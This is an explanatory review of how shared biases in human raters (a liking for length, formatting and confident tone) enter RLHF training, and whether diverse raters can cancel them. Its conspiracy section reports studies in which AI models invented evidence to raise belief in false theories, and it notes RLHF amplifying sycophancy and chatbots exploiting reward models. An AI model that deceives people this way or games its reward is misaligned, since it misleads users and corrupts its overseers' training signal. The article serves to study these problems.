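# Biases that human raters share, and whether diverse raters can protect AI training from them

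## What is a rater bias, and when is it shared?

Developers of AI chatbots train and rank their models partly on human ratings. A rater reads a question and one or more answers to it, then scores the answers or picks the better one. A rater bias is a systematic tendency to score an answer higher or lower for a feature that does not make it better by the standard the rater should be applying. Much of the research concerns length, formatting, fluency and a confident tone, which together make up an answer's polish. A bias is shared to the extent that it shifts nearly all raters' judgments in the same direction. Recruiting more raters from more varied backgrounds, a common remedy for unreliable ratings, works only if the raters' mistakes differ.

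On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, one answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. It won the vote over an answer that gave the size difference correctly, even though the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Surge AI, which reports the case, attributes the result to the wrong answer looking more confident. The company sells human-rated data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with free public votes.

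One such vote does little harm. But if most raters choose the same way, the wrong answer goes into the data as the better one. Nobody later in the process measures the pans to check, and training moves the model towards answers of that kind.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) provides more systematic evidence that raters can choose this way. In the study, GPT-4 answered 40 everyday questions, each in twelve versions that differed in length, factual errors and quality of English. One flawed answer, on coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day. The 377 American crowd workers ranked 100-word answers with several major factual errors above correct answers of half that length, by 1025 points to 970 on the Elo scale used in chess. That gap implies that the longer answer would win about 58% of comparisons between the two. Twenty raters with master's degrees reversed the order,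 scoring the short correct answers 1029 and the long flawed ones 892, though they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Both groups gave their highest score to long, correct answers, which suggests that the crowd workers valued accuracy, but not enough to offset their preference for length.

### How ratings become a training signal

Researchers call the records of such choices preference data. Raters can also give numerical scores or written comments, but *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, notes that rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores. However, rankings lose information. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) point out in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that a single overall judgement hides the reasons and compromises behind it.

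*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that officeholders change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct, longer and more careful in tone. The record contains only the rater's choice, so any of these features could explain it.

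Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns large numbers of these records into a training signal. Developers start with a chatbot, a language model already trained to imitate good answers written by people. They then train a reward model, usually another language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number for each answer. Training adjusts the reward model until its numbers predict the raters' choices as well as possible. Finally, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the raters and a chatbot that moves too far can exploit its errors.

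The link between choices and scores is normally the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and A wins 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. With equal scores, each wins half the time, and with a difference of 2, the higher scorer wins 88% of the time.

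Training applies the formula in reverse. If one answer wins 73 times in 100, the reward model learns a score difference of about 1, whatever the reason for the wins. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) found a similar win rate in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 31,000 judgements by 227 raters. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. That figure reflects both bias and merit, since longer answers are sometimes better.

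The optimisation step can then enlarge a moderate difference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study the case in which raters reward agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but their mathematics applies to any feature. In the idealised solution, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e to the power βr, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a chatbot initially produces a plain right answer and a polished wrong one equally often, and the wrong one's reward is 1 point higher, the wrong answer's share rises to 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula and treats the same votes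 as evidence of quality.

### Why ratings depart from the truth

Part of the departure is random noise. Raters lose concentration, misread a guideline or press the wrong button, and might choose differently tomorrow. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates this noise from disagreement that arises because a task calls on raters' own beliefs and experience. For example, two careful raters may disagree over whether a joke about religion is offensive because their values differ. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) treats such differences as expressions of human diversity, not errors.

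Noise and values are hard to tell apart in practice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings express no settled preference, and that raters often interpret the question differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Noise centred on the true rating would have left the averages roughly unchanged, so the errors of inconsistent raters are not necessarily harmless.

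A bias is systematic, but raters need not all share it. Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 raters, in three groups of 20, who compared answers signed with first names. All three groups leaned towards answers with women's names. Two groups leaned towards names associated with Black people, and the third leaned the other way. The groups therefore shared a gender bias but differed in their racial bias, and neither bias had anything to do with the quality of the answers.

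Shared biases are the hardest to notice from inside a pool of raters, because a routine check on rating quality is whether raters agree, and raters who make the same mistake do agree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point about working conditions in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suggest that stress could push people who work under similar conditions towards the same kinds of answer, and they present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Agreement checks can also miss a shared liking for polished answers.

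### The score equation

A simple equation keeps these parts separate. Write the score that rater i gives to answer a as

s(i, a) = q(a) + (w + dᵢ) · p(a) + e(i, a).

- q(a) is the true quality of the answer, by the standard the rater should be applying.
- p(a) is the amount of polish in the answer.
- w is the shared weight on polish, meaning the average number of points that raters add for each unit of it.
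- dᵢ is the personal deviation of rater i from that weight. It is positive for people whom polish impresses more than average and negative for the rest, and it averages zero over all raters.
- e(i, a) is random noise, with an average of zero.

The bias of rater i is w + dᵢ. When a group deviates in the same direction, its members have similar values of dᵢ. The equation follows the model of Ferrara and colleagues, who represent noise through the logistic function instead of writing it as a separate term. The equation has no term for raters' values because it assumes a single standard of quality. On questions where people legitimately apply different standards, each rater would need a separate q.

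Suppose a plain correct answer has quality 2 and no polish, and a wrong answer has quality 1 and one unit of polish. Unbiased raters would choose the correct answer 73% of the time. If w is 1.5, an average rater scores the wrong answer at 2.5 before noise and chooses it 62% of the time. A rater with a deviation of +1 chooses it 82% of the time. A rater with a deviation of −1 still gives polish some undeserved credit, but too little to score the wrong answer higher before noise, and chooses it only 38% of the time.

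We cannot work out w from the votes alone. If the quality of the polished answer rises from 1 to 2.5 and w falls from 1.5 to 0, every rater votes exactly as before. The same votes could therefore mean that most raters fell for a bad answer or that most recognised a good one. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. If the raters' comparisons overlap enough, votes determine how much more one rater favours a feature than another does, but not the level of preference they all share. Where to draw the line between bias and quality is, in their words, "a normative decision". Settling it requires information from outside the votes, such as an answer key or judgements by people known to be unbiased.

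Even the other parts of the equation take some effort to separate. When an anonymous vote splits evenly, all the raters may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or all may be indifferent but have no way to record a tie. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases. Asking the same people twice helps, because firm supporters repeat their choice and random voters often do not. Letting raters abstain reveals indifference. Neither measure reveals w, because a leaning that everyone shares equally creates no lasting difference between raters.

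### When a preference is a bias and when it is a taste

It can be reasonable to prefer long answers. Someone learning a subject may want every step, even though someone in a hurry may want one line. Extra length can also carry extra information, in which case it belongs in q. Similarly, a tone that is as confident as the evidence warrants gives the reader useful information, and the bias is giving credit for the tone alone.

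A preference for polish counts as a bias when the rater was asked to judge correctness, so the instructions matter. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a dataset in which correctness comes first, and length, fluency, politeness and formatting count only when two answers are otherwise tied. Under those rules, a rater may pick the longer of two correct answers, but not a long wrong answer over a short right one. Many studies are less strict. Wu and Aji note that their criteria included level of detail, so some preference for length was predictable. Hosking and colleagues let one group of raters judge overall quality by whatever criteria they thought important. Factual errors lowered those scores much less than refusals to answer did, which could be partly a matter of taste. A second group was asked to mark factual errors and missed more of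 them in assertive answers, which is harder to attribute to taste.

Where the instructions are vague, another way to tell a bias from a taste is whether the rater would reverse the choice on learning of the error. Surge AI describes a vote between two answers to a request for a way to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. A plan with headings, tables and sample portfolios beat an answer that called the goal mathematically impossible. A voter who found the plan entertaining, and would still vote for it knowing that it could not work, has a taste for such answers, while one who took it for sound financial advice would presumably change the vote. The two votes look identical in the data, and hardly anyone follows up with the voters to tell them apart.

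### The hope placed in diverse raters

A diversity-based safeguard aims to make ratings trustworthy by collecting them from many people of different backgrounds. The hope is that different people make different mistakes. Bullet points may impress one rater and annoy another, and prose that sounds authoritative in one country may sound boastful in the next. With enough raters, these errors should offset one another and leave the quality that all of them were trying to judge. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, one of the unstated assumptions of RLHF is that combining the votes of raters who disagree "recovers the true signal".

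A separate argument for diverse raters rests on values. A panel from one country is a poor guide to what people elsewhere find offensive or useful, no matter how accurate its members are. Even a broad panel does not produce a neutral human preference, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions, because the result depends on who took part and how the developer combined their votes. Outsiders can seldom check either. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that major developers almost entirely stopped describing their raters' backgrounds after 2022.

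Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that rating errors fade as more ratings are added if the errors are independent and centred on the right answer, but that a bias in one direction can remain however many ratings are averaged. In the score equation, pooling shrinks dᵢ and e(i, a) but leaves w unchanged. So it matters whether, across countries, languages and levels of expertise, some people reward polish and others mark it down, or nearly all reward it and differ only in how much. Wu and Aji's two groups ranked the long wrong answers and the short right ones in opposite orders, but both tended to prefer longer text, the experts less strongly than the crowd.

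## Do people miss factual errors in answers that sound sure?

In the main experiment on this question, raters mostly missed the errors in confident answers, so their shared liking for such answers could do more damage. Hosking and colleagues, who knew of no earlier work on how tone affects ratings of AI answers, found that crowd workers marked fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, although the assertive answers contained more. Later studies of medical advice and conspiracy theories also show people accepting false or doubtful content, but none isolates the effect of tone as directly. In another experiment, people did not prefer a plain, authoritative style.

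### What a factual error costs an answer

Hosking and colleagues first examined what an overall quality score captures. They collected 900 texts, which were summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the source data. One group of raters scored each text from 1 to 5. A separate group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition, refusals to answer and details that contradicted the user's request, so nobody in the first group had been told to look for errors before giving a score.

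A regression then estimated how many points each kind of error took off the overall score. Six of the ten kinds lowered it. False statements and altered details lowered the score far less than refusals did. The other four kinds appeared in under 1% of the texts, too rarely to tell whether raters minded them.

The scorers may have penalized false statements only slightly because they noticed them and did not much care, or because they never noticed them. The second group also gave overall scores, but after marking errors, and their scores followed the errors more closely than the first group's did for almost every kind of error. This suggests that people care more about errors once they have looked for them, though part of the closer match could come from people keeping their scores consistent with their own marks.

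The error marks had problems too. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different question. Raters correctly scored it below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it more often as factually false and self-contradictory, even though neither error depends on the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of an answer and then find errors that fit it. If so, a good first impression could lead raters to miss real errors.

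### The same requests in different tones

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested that possibility by adding instructions to some of the requests they gave five models. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. A third asked for complex language and a fourth for very simple language. The remaining requests had no added instruction. Raters saw the resulting 1,500 answers but not the instructions.

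Again, one group scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The instructions might have changed the number of real errors as well as the tone, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The table gives the share of answers in which the crowd and the researchers each found an error, excluding refusals.

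| Tone requested | False statements, crowd | False statements, researchers | Altered details, crowd | Altered details, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd raters and researchers ranked the three tones in opposite orders for false statements. The raters thought cautious answers had the most, when they actually had the fewest. Hosking and colleagues say cautious answers had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

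The table also allows a rough estimate of the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. Even if every answer the raters marked as wrong was wrong, they missed about 43% of the cautious answers that contained a false statement and 91% of the assertive ones. The real rates were probably higher, because raters will have marked some correct answers as wrong.

This complicates the score equation, in which polish adds the same number of points whether an answer is right or wrong. An assertive tone can also protect a wrong answer from a penalty that a right answer would not face. Suppose a rater takes off 1 point for each false statement they notice, and two answers contain the same false statement and differ only in tone. At the detection rates above, the cautious answer would lose 0.57 points on average and the assertive one 0.09. The assertive answer would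 then win roughly six comparisons in ten, even among raters who do not care about tone. The shared weight on assertiveness, w, would therefore be larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

Raters may also like assertiveness for its own sake. Its correlation with overall quality scores was 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show which causes which, since good answers may simply seem more assertive. The rating question also asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, so raters may have given some answers high marks because they were good and therefore convincing.

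Complex language had a weaker relationship with quality (0.53) than sounding sure did, and it distorted the crowd's error marks less. The crowd found false statements at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, while the researchers found them somewhat less often in complex answers (18.6%) than in simple ones (25.0%).

### Limits of the experiment

The gap between the crowd's and the researchers' error rates is large, but it is based on few answers. Spread over five sets of instructions, 300 checks come to about 60 per set, or fewer once refusals are removed. The researchers' figures of 12.5% and 24.6% therefore correspond to roughly six and fourteen wrong answers, too few to be certain that assertive answers contained more errors. The finding that raters overlooked most of the errors in assertive answers is better supported, because raters found errors in only 2.2% of them, compared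 with the researchers' 24.6%.

The "experts" were Hosking and colleagues themselves, who knew what they were testing and concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased. If they checked assertive answers more closely, that would have widened the gap.

The instructions also changed more than tone. The cautious one raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction said it did not know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Under the assertive instruction, the same model began with "Sure!" and gave a recipe. A rater who preferred the second answer might have chosen it for the recipe, not the confidence. The table leaves out refusals, which removes the clearest of these cases but not all of them. A cleaner test would keep every claim in an answer fixed and change only the words that express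 certainty.

The raters were all native English speakers from one recruitment website, Prolific. The results show the average leaning of that pool, but not how evenly its members shared it. The raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they worked quickly. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in each pair. People with more time or a stronger reason to check might have caught more errors.

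The models date from 2023 and were far weaker than current ones. Hosking and colleagues got a first hint of how such ratings affect training by comparing two of them. Meta had trained Llama 2 13B with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, and at any given level of rated quality, its answers were more assertive than those of the other models. Command 52B, which Cohere had also trained using preference scores but with a different method, reached similar quality scores with a humbler tone. They call the comparison preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways, but it does show that an answer can earn a good score without sounding especially sure.

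### Medical advice that people could not check

In one medical study, people without specialist knowledge readily accepted doubtful answers, although the study's link to confidence is weaker than news coverage suggested. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's questions, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, placing 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

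Three experiments followed, each with about 100 people. In the second, 96 participants each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who had written the answers. They rated each answer on several scales, three of which appear below.

| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Completeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |
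| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers on all three measures, in the statistical sense. The low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice. The journal NEJM AI published the study in May 2025, according to DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025). The article's headline adds "even when it's wrong", but the data support the more modest claim that people trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers.

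A confident tone may not have produced this result. In one published example, the doctor was more assertive than GPT-3. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor began with a flat "No" and described the usual treatment, while GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but offered no guarantee. Length does not explain the ratings, because the AI answers were, if anything, slightly shorter.

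Fluency is a more likely explanation. Some of the doctors' answers contained typing errors and broken sentences, and participants rated the AI answers easier to understand (at least 4.48 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the doctors' answers). But the groups of answers did not differ significantly on an automatic readability score. Shekar and colleagues did not edit the answers to vary their fluency, so this explanation remains a guess.

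The accuracy labels are also open to some doubt. An answer could be labeled low-accuracy because most of the physicians replied "maybe", even if none called it wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When other physicians judged AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been better than their label, which would make participants' trust in them less of a mistake.

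*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on chatbots that gave false information. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong" in the researchers' view. A conversational manner differs from an assertive one, since a chatbot can be friendly and tentative at once, but both raise trust without making the content more accurate.

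### Arguments for false conclusions

The evidence from conspiracy theories is larger and involves newer models. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

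The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale among people whose AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 among those whose AI argued against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant, even though 26.5% of the factual claims made for the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of those made against them. The ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results in the second experiment. After hearing invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour.

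Participants also thought more highly of the AI that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory. They also found it less adversarial and more informative (6.15 versus 5.14 on a ten-point scale), and rated the two about equally unbiased. The pattern was the same in the second experiment. If these ratings had been preference data, they would have favoured the model that made more false claims.

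The evidence from the ratings is weaker than the evidence on changes in belief. Pooled across all four experiments, the ratings slightly favor the AI that argued against the theories, and the paper does not reconcile this with its earlier results. The ratings may also have a cause other than missed errors. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so one AI supported their suspicions while the other challenged them. Costello and colleagues note that this could explain why the first seemed less adversarial. Both versions were told to persuade, so the comparison does not show what would happen if one of them had sounded unsure. It does show that false claims did the AI little harm when people could not easily check them during the conversation.

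Checking each claim would not have fully solved the problem. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims were most accurate. In those conversations, belief still rose among people whose AI argued for the theory, by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. The AI could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A rater who verified every sentence of such an answer might find no errors and still reach a false conclusion.

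Accurate arguments did have some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of participants changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the third experiment, when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its arguments for the theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. After a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims, participants in the first experiment believed their theory less than they had at the start. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft fell to 10%.

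The fourth experiment used four more advanced models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when arguing for a theory, and between 41% and 89% of their supporting claims were false. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell. More advanced models therefore did not make people better at noticing falsehoods, and the change in belief depended on whether the model would produce them.

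These experiments also suggest how widely people share this susceptibility. Costello and colleagues estimated how much each participant's belief in a theory depended on whether the AI argued for or against it. The difference was 39.1 points in the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least persuadable quarter. Political views, religiosity, race and age did not reliably predict whose beliefs moved further, and more education reduced the effect only slightly. The estimate combines justified and unjustified changes of mind, so it does not measure a bias directly. But it is consistent with a bias that nearly everyone shares to different degrees, at least within one country.

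### When confidence did not pay

Another experiment suggests that people do not automatically reward an authoritative style. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 statements were true. Participants gave a first answer and could then ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles. The plainest style, called Oracle, stated the most important evidence. Others explained the reasoning step by step, asked questions, added loosely related facts or tried to mislead.

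Oracle was among the styles that most helped participants reach the right answer, but they ranked it only in the middle. Their favourite was Alternative Framing, which surrounded the relevant evidence with distracting context and did not significantly improve their accuracy. They disliked advice that left them with questions or took longer to use. Here too, participants' preferences did not match what helped them answer accurately, but a preference for the most direct voice did not cause the mismatch.

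This is weaker evidence against Hosking and colleagues than it may seem. The Oracle advice was true, so the experiment could not show whether a confident tone hides errors. The advice also stated the evidence plainly, without the persuasive language that Hosking and colleagues requested from their models. Each style appeared with a different set of only five statements, and Sabouri and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. One result supports Hosking and colleagues, because participants became more confident in their answers after advice in every style, including those that did not make them more accurate.

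The findings may conflict partly because some errors were easier to notice than others. One of the styles that Sabouri and colleagues tested added absurdities to otherwise accurate advice, such as a claim that noble gases maintain a "high-class stature". Participants spotted these, complained about them and still improved their accuracy. Hosking and colleagues' raters missed mistakes that models had made while trying to answer, and finding those often required a search. A confident tone probably does little for a wrong answer unless the error is hard to notice.

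Feedback may also matter. Sabouri and colleagues told participants after every statement whether their final answer was correct, so people could learn which advisers had given them bad advice. Deliberately misleading advice ended up among the least popular styles. People who give preference ratings seldom get such feedback, because usually nobody has the correct answers to check against.

People may also take more care when their reputation is at stake. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theories changed these posts far more than arguments for them did, even though both shifted private beliefs by similar amounts. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about spreading something that might be false. Anonymous raters don't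 put their reputations at risk in this way.

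## Do people reward length and formatting beyond what they add?

People reward length for its own sake in some settings, but no study has measured how much of the general preference for longer answers is bias. In five large collections of ratings, people chose longer answers more often than shorter ones. That alone is weak evidence of bias because doubling an answer's length, unlike making it sound more confident, almost always adds content, which may be useful.

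It is impossible to tell from votes alone whether raters preferred an answer for its quality or its polish, and longer answers tend to have more of both. A rater who picks the longer of two answers about removing a wine stain may have valued its added warning against rubbing, or may have liked the look of a fuller reply. Formatting raises the same problem, since numbered steps can make instructions easier to follow.

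### Ways to separate length from content

Researchers can compare two answers from the same model to avoid confusing a model's strength with its wordiness. When the answers come from different models, the stronger model may also be wordier, and a vote for its answer then looks like a vote for length. Even when both answers come from one model, the longer one may cover the question better.

Another option is to adjust for quality. If people have rated the accuracy of each answer, a regression can estimate whether length still predicts votes among answers with equal ratings. But if raters give long answers higher accuracy scores because they look thorough, the scores are biased too, and the adjustment hides part of the bias. Accuracy scores also leave out other merits, such as a helpful example, and the regression will attribute their effect on votes to length.

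The most direct test is to lengthen an answer without adding information and show each version to different people. If the ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the extra words must be the cause. But extra words are rarely useless, since even a restatement can help a reader who missed the point the first time.

### How often the longer answer wins

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) present software in *Feedback Forensics* that measures how closely people's choices between answers follow particular traits. They tested 40 traits, including verbosity, politeness and structured formatting. For each pair of answers, an AI model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) picks the answer that shows a trait more, or reports no difference. The software then compares the AI's picks with the choices that people made.

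The comparison produces two numbers. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the AI picked one answer over the other for that trait. Cohen's kappa measures how far the AI's picks and the human choices agree beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance alone would produce. The AI sees the two answers in random order, so pₑ is 0.5 and the formula reduces to κ = 2pₒ − 1. If people choose the more verbose answer half the time, kappa is 0. If they choose it 75% of the time, kappa is 0.5, and if they always avoid it, kappa is −1.

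Findeis and colleagues multiply the two numbers to get a trait's strength:

strength = κ × relevance.

Without the relevance term, rare traits would dominate. In one dataset, the trait with the highest kappa was offensiveness, which differed in only 70 of 10,000 pairs.

They applied the method to three datasets. The first is a sample of 10,000 English conversations from mid-2024 on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. The second is MultiPref, in which recruited raters judged 10,000 pairs. The third is PRISM, with about 8,000 conversations, many on controversial subjects. The table gives the strength of four traits. The percentages in brackets, calculated from the published kappas, show how often people chose the answer with more of a trait when the AI rated the two answers differently on that trait.

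| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 (58%) | 0.34 (68%) | 0.26 (64%) |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 (62%) | 0.23 (75%) | 0.09 (73%) |
| More factually correct | 0.11 (68%) | 0.07 (76%) | 0.13 (76%) |
| More confident statements | 0.10 (62%) | 0.06 (65%) | 0.10 (61%) |

People favoured longer answers in all three datasets, about twice as strongly in MultiPref as on Chatbot Arena. In MultiPref, experts had a slightly weaker preference for length than non-experts.

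For formatting, strength was lowest in PRISM because few of its answers had much formatting, not because its raters were indifferent to it. The AI found a difference in structure in only 20% of PRISM's pairs, compared with 71% on Chatbot Arena. When there was a difference, PRISM raters chose the more structured answer more often than Arena voters did.

Chatbot Arena voters also favored correct answers. When the AI judged one answer more factually correct, voters chose it 68% of the time, a higher rate than for the longer or the better-formatted answer. Correctness still had a lower strength than verbosity, about the same as confident statements, because the AI saw a difference in correctness in only 30% of pairs, compared with 96% for verbosity. So voters may respond more reliably to correctness than to length, but length could affect almost every vote.

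The correctness figures are the least certain in the table. Two of the researchers checked the AI's labels by labelling 101 Arena pairs themselves. Where both they and the AI saw a difference, the AI agreed with them 95% of the time about which answer was more verbose but only 64% of the time about which was more correct. The AI also tended to pick the same answer as more correct, better structured, longer and more confident. Findeis and colleagues note that these traits may often go together in reality, but that the AI's own biases may exaggerate the link. Some of the apparent preference for correct answers could therefore be a preference for longer, better structured or more confident ones.

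Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, estimated how win rates vary with length using 80,205 votes, excluding ties, from compar:IA, the French government's equivalent of Chatbot Arena. An answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival (one log unit longer) won 13.9 percentage points more often. If the effect is linear in the logarithm of length, doubling the length would add about 9.6 points, so an answer twice as long as an otherwise evenly matched rival would win about 60% of the time.

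The estimate is precise, with a standard error of 0.4 points, but it does not isolate the effect of length. The regression gave each pair of models its own baseline for each month but did not control for which model wrote which answer. If one model was both better and wordier than the other, its wins counted towards the length effect. The 13.9 points therefore combine a preference for length, for whatever the extra text contained, and for models that happen to write more.

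### Adjusting for quality

A study of medical answers comes closer to separating these preferences, because the same people who chose between answers also rated their quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The clinicians did not know which of 13 models had written each answer. They scored answers from −2 to +2 on accuracy, harmlessness and several other scales, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe content.

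The winning answers were longer than the losing ones. Clinicians gave the most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a negative score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models were not all tested on the same cases, so a model with a worse record may have had harder questions.

In individual votes, the clinicians' choices matched their own quality ratings much better than the paper's title suggests. In the roughly 5,170 comparisons for which Elhassan and colleagues had full ratings, clinicians rated the chosen answer more accurate than the rejected one in 61%, equally accurate in 37% and less accurate in 2%. When clinicians rated one answer more accurate, they chose it about 97% of the time. The chosen answer scored lower on harmlessness in 4% of votes. Length could have influenced choices most in the many ties, where the rating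 gave clinicians no reason to prefer either answer.

Elhassan and colleagues then tested how well different features predicted the votes, using a measure of fit on which higher values mean better predictions. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which they group as surface features, scored slightly higher, at 0.588. Refusals and advice to seek further help scored close to zero. All the features together scored 0.731.

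The two main groups overlap heavily, since their separate scores add up to far more than 0.731. Adding the surface features to the accuracy and harmlessness ratings raised the fit by only about 0.18, which suggests that roughly 30% of the surface features' predictive power was independent of those ratings.

Even that 30% is not all bias. Clinicians rated clarity and completeness, and both can be real merits in medical advice. An answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, for example, is worse for being incomplete. But clinicians gave the ratings and the votes together, so a good first impression could have raised both. Hosking and colleagues saw signs of this when raters found factual errors in answers that were merely off-topic. If clinicians gave some long answers higher accuracy scores because the answers looked thorough, the 30% understates the bias.

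Length may also make quality harder to judge. Among short answers, the models that clinicians preferred tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62, but among long answers the correlation was only 0.01. Both correlations are imprecise because there were so few models. Long answers also had a negative accuracy score about 50% of the time, compared with 24% for short ones, though part of this gap may come from difficult cases, which call for longer answers and produce more mistakes.

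### Keeping the content fixed

Votes for the same text on compar:IA differed greatly depending on how it appeared on screen. From March 2026, to save money, the site sometimes answered a repeated question with a stored answer from the same model. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while stored ones appeared almost at once. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared almost at once.

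Delivery also affected the reasons voters gave. When the same text appeared all at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The experiment varied delivery, not length, but it casts doubt on the defence that people prefer longer answers because they are more complete. Voters who give that reason may be sincerely reporting an impression that has little to do with what the answer covers.

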